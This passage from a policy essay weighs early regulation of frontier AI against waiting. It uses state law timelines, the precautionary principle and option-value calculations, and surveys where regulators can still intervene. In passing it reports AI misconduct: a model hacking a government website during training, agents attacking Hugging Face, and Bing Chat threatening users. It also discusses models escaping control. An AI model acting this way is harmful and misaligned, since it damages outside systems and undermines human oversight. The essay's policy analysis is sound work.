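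| Illinois SB 315: disclosure to the state, whistleblower protection | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | About 11 months |
| Illinois SB 315: safety frameworks, independent audits | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | About 23 months |

If the Illinois count starts with the original SB 315, each of its delays is about a year longer.

The claim that law takes years is true of the European Act but only partly true of the state laws, where legislators chose much of the delay. Of the 23 months before Illinois's audit duty begins, about 18 come after the governor's signature. A legislature could shorten that period, although companies and auditors need some time to prepare.

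The state laws may have been quick because they are mild. SB 53 followed the stricter SB 1047, which Senator Wiener had introduced in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. From that first bill, California took nearly two years to bind developers with a weaker law. Illinois could then borrow much of its law's text from California and New York. A substantive rule with no existing law to copy would probably take longer, though four laws are too few to establish this.

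Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. On 23 July 2026, two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models. Four months later its text was still changing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Even a one-year delay is long in this field. The participants in the novice biology trial received newer models within eight weeks, so a law that takes a year to become binding will probably apply to models its drafters never saw. A government that waits for evidence before drafting adds this delay to the wait. Its safeguard will be in time only if the harm occurs at least that long after the evidence appears, or if the government already has powers it can use sooner.

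### The burden on developers and the fear of overreach

Developers may object that 15 sets of duties are too many. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork generally burdens a company far less than limits on what it may build. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments.

This is a good answer for the largest companies, but smaller developers may have made no such commitments. The New York law deals with much of the problem by imposing its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as National Law Review's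 *New York RAISE Act* explains.

Conflicting state laws could add to the cost. California allows 15 days to report an incident, New York allows three, and only Illinois requires independent audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it rests on the association's assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI. The conflict seems modest for frontier developers, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised.

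The duties may carry penalties too light to change what companies do. Infobae reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for the biggest ones. A company that expected a report to damage its business might risk the fine rather than file it.

Others worry that process rules will gradually lead to much stricter ones, because the reports they require will give legislators reasons to restrict AI and plaintiffs reasons to sue. Casper and colleagues admit that this happens and can harm companies, but they answer that reports restrict nothing by themselves. Legislators who later adopt limits will have been persuaded by the information, and a democracy should not protect itself from information about the products its citizens use.

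Amodei moved from supporting disclosure laws to supporting a substantive rule, which is the kind of shift critics fear. But he changed his mind because of what a model could do, as Casper and colleagues would expect.

Rules can also become weaker. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

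The reply about persuasion is less convincing if legislators misread the reports they receive. A report that a model helped with a biological task may alarm them needlessly if it omits the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond existing tools. This is a reason to include the marginal risk, and perhaps to have independent experts review the reports, rather than to do without reports.

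### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

A suspension of research is a substantive rule, so the case for process rules does not justify it. A government that restricts research before anyone has proved harm needs a reason to act on less evidence than usual. Opponents of waiting cite the size and permanence of the harm they fear.

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, one of the best-known attacks on the precautionary principle. Sunstein says the principle threatens to be paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. But Druzin and colleagues point out that he makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators need less evidence that the harm is probable and should keep a large margin of safety. He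 still expects them to choose the least costly way to achieve that margin.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the lack of a reliable probability as a reason not to restrict AI, while Sunstein sees it as part of the justification for precaution. They disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, so more data would not settle the matter.

Sunstein's exception needs a limit, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost anything, including from a failure to develop AI. The Center for AI Policy argues that experts can sometimes foresee a disaster without statistics on similar ones. In the 1980s, it says, geologists were reasonably confident that Mount St. Helens would erupt for the first time in over a century. But they understood how volcanoes work and could measure what this one was doing, and nobody understands advanced AI nearly as well. The group also cites the intelligence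 that the FBI held before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but those warnings look clearer in hindsight, since investigators also receive many that come to nothing.

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction by AI, because the precautionary principle has become a general principle of law and states have a duty to protect the right to life. A tribunal's opinion on seabed activities offers a possible limit to the exception. It held that states must take precautions when the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a standard that requires more than speculation but does not require proof.

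It is doubtful that international law imposes such a duty for AI. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars confine it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact meaning remains unclear. A weaker reading, under which the principle permits governments to act on uncertain evidence but does not compel them to, is easier to defend. In a dispute over asbestos, the organization's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted AI early could use this reasoning to defend its restrictions against another state's challenge, but not to force that state to adopt similar ones.

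Small island states made a moral argument against waiting during the climate negotiations of 1991. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador, said they could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This argument is strong when the first clear evidence of a harm would be the harm itself, but weaker when smaller accidents are likely to come first and leave time to respond.

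Druzin and colleagues go further and would require developers to prove that their products are safe. They say nobody should authorise an AI product for sale until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. Their best reason, taken from a dissenting judge in a nuclear tests case, is that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. Casper and colleagues' account of selective disclosure supports this. But the standard is close to the strong form of precaution, since people never fully understand the effects of a general-purpose technology in advance. The International Court of Justice also declined in 2010 to read a reversed burden of proof into a treaty on a shared river.

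A rule on sales would also come too late for a danger that arises during research or training. Sunstein's exception could in principle cover such a danger, but his requirement to use the least costly means would still apply. A government that relied on the exception to suspend research would have to explain why less costly measures, such as compulsory testing or tighter laboratory security, would not give enough protection.

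## Calculating when waiting is worth the risk

Sunstein's requirement to use the least costly safeguard is hard to apply without comparing the costs of acting and waiting. Waiting costs the least if the danger turns out not to exist, but possibly the most if it does. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, and their methods can favor either acting or waiting, depending on which is harder to reverse.

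### Which step is hard to reverse

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business investment. A company that can build a factory either this year or next year has a real option. It gives up that option if it builds now, because it can't get its money back if demand then falls. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The benefits of a new rule must therefore cover both its direct costs and the value of the flexibility regulators lose by adopting it.

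He does not estimate what this option is worth, but he argues that Americans already have a good deal of protection while they wait. He cites more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers. For existential risks, he writes that detection is more important than prevention, which is true only if someone can still act on what they detect.

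Rinehart treats the rule as the step that is hard to reverse. Environmental economists used the same reasoning half a century earlier to defend caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that caution also has an option value when harm is irreversible. For example, when nobody yet knows how valuable a forest is, leaving it alone keeps both options open because clearing it for farming cannot be undone.

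OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example in which preserving a forest turns out to be worth either 320 or 60, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. Someone who waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, and gets 320 or 140. Promising to preserve it forever yields 320 or 60. Clearing it immediately rules out the 320, and a conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out this loss because it compares only average outcomes.

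Fisher (1997) later proved in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this option is mathematically equivalent to the investor's real option. Both have value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

The same mathematics can therefore support opposite policies on AI. Option value favours delaying a law that is hard to repeal. It also favours delaying the publication of a model's weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published, and a government may need a law to impose that delay.

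Acting and waiting are often both hard to reverse. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a pollution policy that costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion. A conventional analysis would recommend adopting it immediately. But suppose that in ten years people will know whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and would want the policy only if it does $30. Waiting is then better by $87 million. If the pollution disappears half as fast, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if society could recover 90% of the policy's cost by later reversing it.

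Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this example. When Pindyck changes the possible damage from $10 or $30 a ton to $0 or $40, the average stays the same but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. Supporters of waiting could apply this reasoning to AI, whose effects are very uncertain. However, Pindyck assumes that a policy adopted after ten years will stop all further pollution just as well as one adopted immediately. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether a late rule would still work.

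### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C the cost of a rule that prevents it, and H the cost of the harm if nobody prevents it. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, both the evidence and an effective rule arrive in time.

A government that acts now pays C whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits pays nothing if there is no danger. If there is one, it either pays C for a late rule or suffers H, so the expected cost of waiting is:

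p[qC + (1 − q)H]

Waiting is better when this is less than C, which requires q to be greater than (H − C/p) / (H − C). If p is 0.1, C is 10 and H is 1,000, q must exceed about 0.91. With the same p and C but an H of 200, q must exceed about 0.53. If H is below 100, waiting is better even if the late rule never arrives, because the expected harm is less than the cost of preventing it.

The answer also depends on p. The table gives the value that q must exceed for waiting to have the lower expected loss, with C still at 10. The last two rows use the experts' and then the forecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from the 2022 tournament.

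| Probability that the danger is real | H = 200 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 3% | Waiting always wins | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.38% | Waiting always wins | Waiting always wins | 0.74 |

When the harm is only 100 times the cost of the rule, the experts and the forecasters could reasonably choose opposite policies. When it is 1,000 times the cost, both would need to be fairly confident that a late rule would arrive in time to justify waiting. Extinction would presumably be worse still, so people who take that danger seriously have less reason to argue about p and more to argue about q.

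### When the early rule is a poor one

These figures assume that an early rule works perfectly, which Newsom and Amodei doubted. If the rule averts only half the expected harm, with p at 0.1 and H at 1,000, acting now has an expected cost of 60, made up of 10 for the rule and 50 for the remaining harm. Waiting has an expected cost of 10.9 if q is 0.9, and its cost stays lower as long as q is above about 0.40.

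This is probably the strongest numerical argument for waiting, but it depends on two further assumptions. One is that the late rule works perfectly. If it also averts only half the harm, waiting at the same q costs 55.9, which is only slightly better than acting now. For waiting to be much better, legislators have to learn enough from the delay to write a much better rule.

The other assumption is that legislators never improve the early rule. Suppose they replace it with a perfect one, at no extra cost, in every case where a waiting government would have adopted one. If q is 0.9, acting early then costs 15, which is still more than waiting, but the gap shrinks from about 49 to about 4. If q is 0.8, acting early costs 20, slightly less than the 20.8 for waiting. So a flawed early rule is much easier to defend if it expires or a regulator can revise it than if, as Amodei fears, legislators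 are slow to correct it.

### Paying for better evidence

A government can also spend money to make waiting safer. Suppose q is 0.80 and the early rule again works perfectly. Waiting costs 20.8, while acting now costs 10. Suppose a process rule, such as a duty to test and report, costs k and raises q to 0.95. Waiting then costs 5.95 + k, so it costs less than acting now if k is below 4.05.

In this example, a government should be willing to pay up to about 40% of the cost of the substantive rule for the information that lets it wait. A process rule that costs between 4.05 and 14.85 is still better than waiting without one, but the substantive rule is cheaper than either option.

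The result depends on how much the process rule raises q. If q rises only to 0.90, waiting costs 10.9 + k, so acting now costs less even if the reports cost nothing. The reports raise q only if someone with the power to act reads them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock use option value to argue that governments should build this kind of capacity now, before anyone knows whether AI will transform society. Their version of keeping options open requires much more government activity than Rinehart's.

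### What each side would dispute

Each side would reject some of the assumptions behind these figures. In the table, "the threshold" is the value that q must exceed for waiting to have the lower expected loss, which is 0.91 in the original example.

| Assumption | Who disputes it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| People can estimate p | Opponents of restrictions, such as Narayanan and Kapoor | The formula gives no answer |
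| C includes every cost of the rule | Supporters of waiting, who add lost products and weaker competition | If C is 50, the threshold falls to 0.53 |
| An early rule prevents all the harm | Supporters of waiting, such as Newsom | If it prevents half, the threshold falls to 0.40 |
| The rule binds everyone who could cause the harm | Critics of state laws, such as Lofgren | The early rule prevents less harm, and so may the late one |
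| A late rule costs no more than an early one | Supporters of early rules, who cite Collingridge | If it costs 50, the threshold rises to 0.95 |
| No harm occurs before a late rule arrives | Supporters of early rules, such as Lord Holmes | Waiting costs more |
| A waiting government never acts on a false alarm | Supporters of waiting, such as Casado, who stress false alarms | Waiting costs more, because the government sometimes pays for a needless rule |
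| A cost counts equally whenever it falls | Supporters of waiting can object that later costs should count for less | Waiting costs less |
| Average cost is the right test | Supporters of early rules who follow Sunstein | Catastrophes count for more than their average cost |
| Wider use of AI does not change q | Supporters of waiting who expect people to learn from use | Early limits on use could reduce q |

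Most of these disputes are about facts that someone could investigate, but Sunstein's margin of safety is a choice about values. The calculation requires a separate estimate of q, which depends on whether governments notice a danger while they can still intervene. When the possible harm is very large compared with the cost of the rule, the argument that "we can always regulate later" works by this calculation only if q is high.

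### Learning with time and learning from use

Economists disagree about the last assumption in the table. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

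Each year without a disaster makes people less afraid of one. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were coming, then μ falls by about λμ(1 − μ) each year without one. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster, if one were coming, would take 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

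The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back to the old technology, and that damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

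A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when the possible damage is large, because faster improvement makes a disaster worse and makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, a technology that improves faster should spread faster.

Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this by taxing its use at rates that vary by sector, or by barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Option value favours early regulation here because society should delay using the technology.

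They warn that nobody knows the real values of their parameters, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. In their model, the technology keeps improving at the same rate even if no sector uses it. The model can therefore support limits on use, but it cannot show whether research should be suspended.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using AI. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

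Some illustrative numbers show what this changes. Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the probability of harm is 27%, the expected damage is 1.08 per period, so a government that could learn nothing would never adopt AI. But if it can reverse adoption, it should adopt AI fully in the first period. It expects to lose 0.08 at first, but it then knows whether AI is harmful, and there is a 73% chance that it can go on to enjoy the benefit safely. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the formula for the highest acceptable probability with a minus sign where his own payoffs require a plus, but his conclusion survives the correction.)

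The result changes if adoption is irreversible. At a 27% probability of harm, the government should begin with about 45% of full use, which lets it learn something without fully committing. At 20%, a government that could learn nothing would adopt AI fully, but one that can learn from use should begin with about 69%. Learning by doing thus leads a pessimistic government to adopt more AI at first and an optimistic one to adopt less. With lab learning, neither government needs to adopt AI early to gain information, and the optimistic one should hold back if it cannot reverse adoption.

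Arrow and Fisher's result was already known to have exceptions. *Option Value and Flexibility* calls it the "irreversibility effect" and notes that it has limits. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* showed that the effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and used the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might help people learn, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. So the disagreement is mainly about whether learning from laboratory tests or learning from use is more common, and AI provides examples of both. Researchers could run the novice biology trial in a laboratory, but users found that Bing Chat threatened people. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products such as medicines, but work less well where people change their behaviour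 in response to AI, as students and social media users do.

Gans's argument therefore supports letting people try a new teaching tool, but it is a poor argument for releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. He had in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and the government in his model can still stop in the second period. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nothing left to correct. In a later paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans reports that measures applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That also seems more plausible for harms that a company could afford to pay for.

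### Limits on speed

A government may not know which kind of learning it faces. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds in one model. A firm decides how far to develop or deploy a technology and cannot reverse what it has done. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger, but may care less about harm to others or gain more if the technology succeeds.

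Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in from use or the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's. A firm that stays below the cap sees value in keeping the technology small until it knows more, and society benefits from that caution too. Under their assumptions, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later have good reason to replace.

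The result supports a substantive rule that starts early and changes often, which would answer Amodei's worry about rigid laws better than a fixed limit. But such a rule needs a regulator that can measure the scale of the technology, enforce a hard cap and revise it promptly, and the AI laws adopted so far give regulators little of that power. The model also includes only one firm, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor elsewhere will go faster.

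Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when it does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and assumes that this research uses the same computing power as work on more capable models. The value of another month's pause then depends partly on how much of that computing power goes to safety. If developers spend the month on other things, or if safety research achieves little, the pause mostly postpones both the danger and the benefits.

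## Whether regulators can still intervene later

In the worked example, waiting for proof of a very large harm made sense only if both the evidence and an effective rule were likely to arrive in time. Whether they do depends on which intervention points are still open when the evidence appears, and on whether anyone at those points has the legal power to act.

### Why there may be enough time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that regulators will still have time to intervene later. They accept that a better AI method can appear suddenly, but argue that people then have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work, which took decades with earlier technologies. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas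 Edison's first central generating station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test predictions partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and their regulators good reason to go slowly.

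Some of the essay's figures date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of work hours. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) has newer evidence. Narayanan and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models became much more capable, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

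Regulators have also acted quickly after some failures. Automated trading probably contributed to a stock market crash in May 2010. About five weeks later, American regulators approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share whose price moves too fast. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a self-driving car company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In both cases the regulator already had the authority it needed. The federal road safety agency took much longer with Tesla's driver-assistance software, investigating it for more than two years before Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023. These cases support writing detailed rules later, but not waiting until then to give regulators the power to act.

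Another reason for confidence that regulators can intervene later is that training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on this argument. They think that the methods are already widely known, that a state can easily afford the cost, and that monitoring data centres will become impractical as training gets cheaper. Both views may be right over different periods, since chip controls can limit who trains the most capable model this year but probably can't stop others from training a model as capable a few years later.

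Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on resilience, society's capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or pay experts to find weaknesses in the software of hospitals and power grids. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses, so they remain useful after a model has spread.

### Where slow adoption gives no protection

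Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about misuse in their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They say that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy, and that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change. They also say that openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming.

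Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, gives a similar estimate in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*. He says new AI capabilities turn up in fraud against bank contact centres three to six months after their release, while defenders can respond only as fast as procurement allows. He has a reason to stress the danger, since he sells a defence against such fraud. But if he is even roughly right, a government has to pay for resilience before the attacks begin, because a hospital gains little from being able to repair its software after an attack has shut it down.

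Narayanan and Kapoor also assumed in their first essay that risks come mainly from the use of AI, and that the pace of development therefore matters little. The OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website during training is a clear counterexample. Their later essay objects to rules that burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm. That objection is reasonable when a criminal misuses a company's product, but weak when, as here, the company's own model does the damage before anyone can buy it.

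*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more general objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### Research and training

A laboratory's managers can stop a research project on the day they decide to, but almost nobody else can stop one that quickly. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. American researchers don't need a federal permit to work on AI methods.

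If the US government tried to stop researchers from sharing a method, it would also face a discouraging precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that federal officials once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions. Once researchers publish a method or take it to another employer, stopping the original project achieves much less.

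Outsiders have more opportunity to intervene during training, because it takes time and a great deal of equipment. The company can halt a run immediately, as OpenAI did after an incident in September 2026. Whoever supplies the computing power could in principle cut it off. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ computing operations in training, so the Commission may learn of a large run before it ends. But the Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a run, and the exemption for development makes it doubtful that a court would find an implied one.

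The US President has broad powers, but they are poorly suited to stopping dangerous AI research. Export controls can keep chips from foreign developers but not from American ones. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the President require companies to prioritize government orders and provide information. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report large training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president might try to use the law to stop a training run, but courts could well rule against it. The government can also label a company a supply chain risk, as it did with Anthropic, but this mainly restricts purchases by the government and its contractors, so the company can keep training models.

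A company can still delete a model after training it, but theft is harder to reverse because the company cannot delete a copy that someone else holds.

### Use inside the company

Companies can use a model for months before outsiders learn what it can do. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It found that much of the company's recent progress was in models nobody outside the company could use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October and had released none of them.

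METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the delay. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models.

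METR was there because Anthropic had invited it. European law may not give the Commission a right to similar access. According to a recital to the AI Act, which helps courts interpret the Act, the duties concerning models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for a model that only helps its researchers. The Commission could reply that the research is essential to the products the company sells, but the dispute would take time.

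American federal law gives outsiders no general right to inspect such models either. New York will require developers to summarise the risks of internal use, but this requirement does not give regulators the power to stop that use.

Reports of accidents could alert regulators sooner. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, discusses the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless officials interpret the Act with its purpose in mind.

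For now, only the company can act immediately, by restricting a model or switching it off. It is less able to undo what has already happened. If the model has escaped or someone has stolen it, switching off the original is not enough. If staff have used the model to design a successor, deleting the model does not remove what they learned.

### Release on a company's own servers

Public authorities have their clearest powers at release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, examining the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk at European level, the Commission can ask the company to add safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide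 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers go well beyond the reporting duties in the three American state laws. But a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so customers may be using a dangerous one before an investigation starts. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. And because the Commission's authority covers only the European market, a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

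The US has no federal licence for frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. However, the agency acted because Everalbum had allegedly misled its users, and a company that is honest about a dangerous model may not have broken any consumer law.

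A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it within hours. Doing so becomes harder as customers come to depend on the model, which is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. A regulator may also hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and public offices use every day, even if it has the power.

### Published and stolen weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, the European Commission could make it remove the download but could not erase the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain those copies to remove safeguards. The same is true if a thief leaks the weights of a closed model.

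Narayanan and Kapoor count both the publication and the theft of model weights among the shocks that society should prepare for, but they oppose bans on publication. They argue that if only a few companies control advanced models, only those companies' researchers have the access that some safety research needs. Many services would also rely on the same models, so one weakness could expose all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A ban would also fail badly if the weights leaked anyway and nobody had prepared other defences.

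In their later essay, they compare AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium. Even with that physical bottleneck, enforcement has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and some military action. AI has no equally firm bottleneck, and they expect restrictions to delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most.

They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, but their estimate also counts against waiting to legislate. The quickest of the state duties described earlier took about 11 months to go from a bill to a binding rule. If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, a legislature that starts drafting when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability will probably finish after an open model with that capability is available to download.

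A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. A government that wants this delay needs the power to impose it before the weights are published. Publishing a model that adds little risk does society little harm, even though it can't be undone, so the case for such a power is much stronger for models that testers have found dangerous.

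### After a model has spread

Regulators can still act on a model's uses after many firms have built it into their products. A health regulator can take a faulty diagnostic tool off the market, and an equality body can challenge a biased recruitment program. They may need anything from weeks to years, depending on their powers, as the cases of Cruise and Tesla suggest. The remedy itself can be quick where the maker controls the software. Tesla, for example, carried out most of its recall by updating the software over the internet.

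The case for later intervention is strongest where harm usually builds up in cases that people can see and compensate. Intervention there also has fewer ways of failing completely, since each regulator covers only part of the problem. The case is much weaker for someone who uses a downloaded model to attack a power grid, because that person has no permit to lose and no product to recall. Thompson, a journalist who accepts most of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy, is far more worried than they are about such attacks. He argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect.

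### Whether AI-run research is shortening the time

These time estimates all assume a certain pace of AI research, and AI systems now do part of that research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" meant that Claude did most of the work while people supervised. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

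Narayanan pointed out that the highest level on Anthropic's scale, full autonomy, was still at 0%. He also warned against equating delegated tasks with faster progress. He wrote that many software teams already let AI write almost all their code but release products only moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much users have gained.

METR reached a less reassuring conclusion two months later. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from an index of many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said the true acceleration might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three, according to Infobae's *Anthropic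 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about this figure. If it is right, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

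The estimate has other weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder ones, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's staff gave quick, informal estimates that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these as very weak evidence.

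Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress could help it attract investors.

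*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions another objection. Some sceptics think Anthropic's progress comes from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power to run experiments and AI assistants, so the sceptics may be partly right.

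### A faster pace and a feedback loop

Doubling the pace of research does not necessarily create a feedback loop. Suppose each new model makes research s times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size needs d times as much work. If one improvement takes T months, the next takes T × d/s months, so progress speeds up only if s is greater than d.

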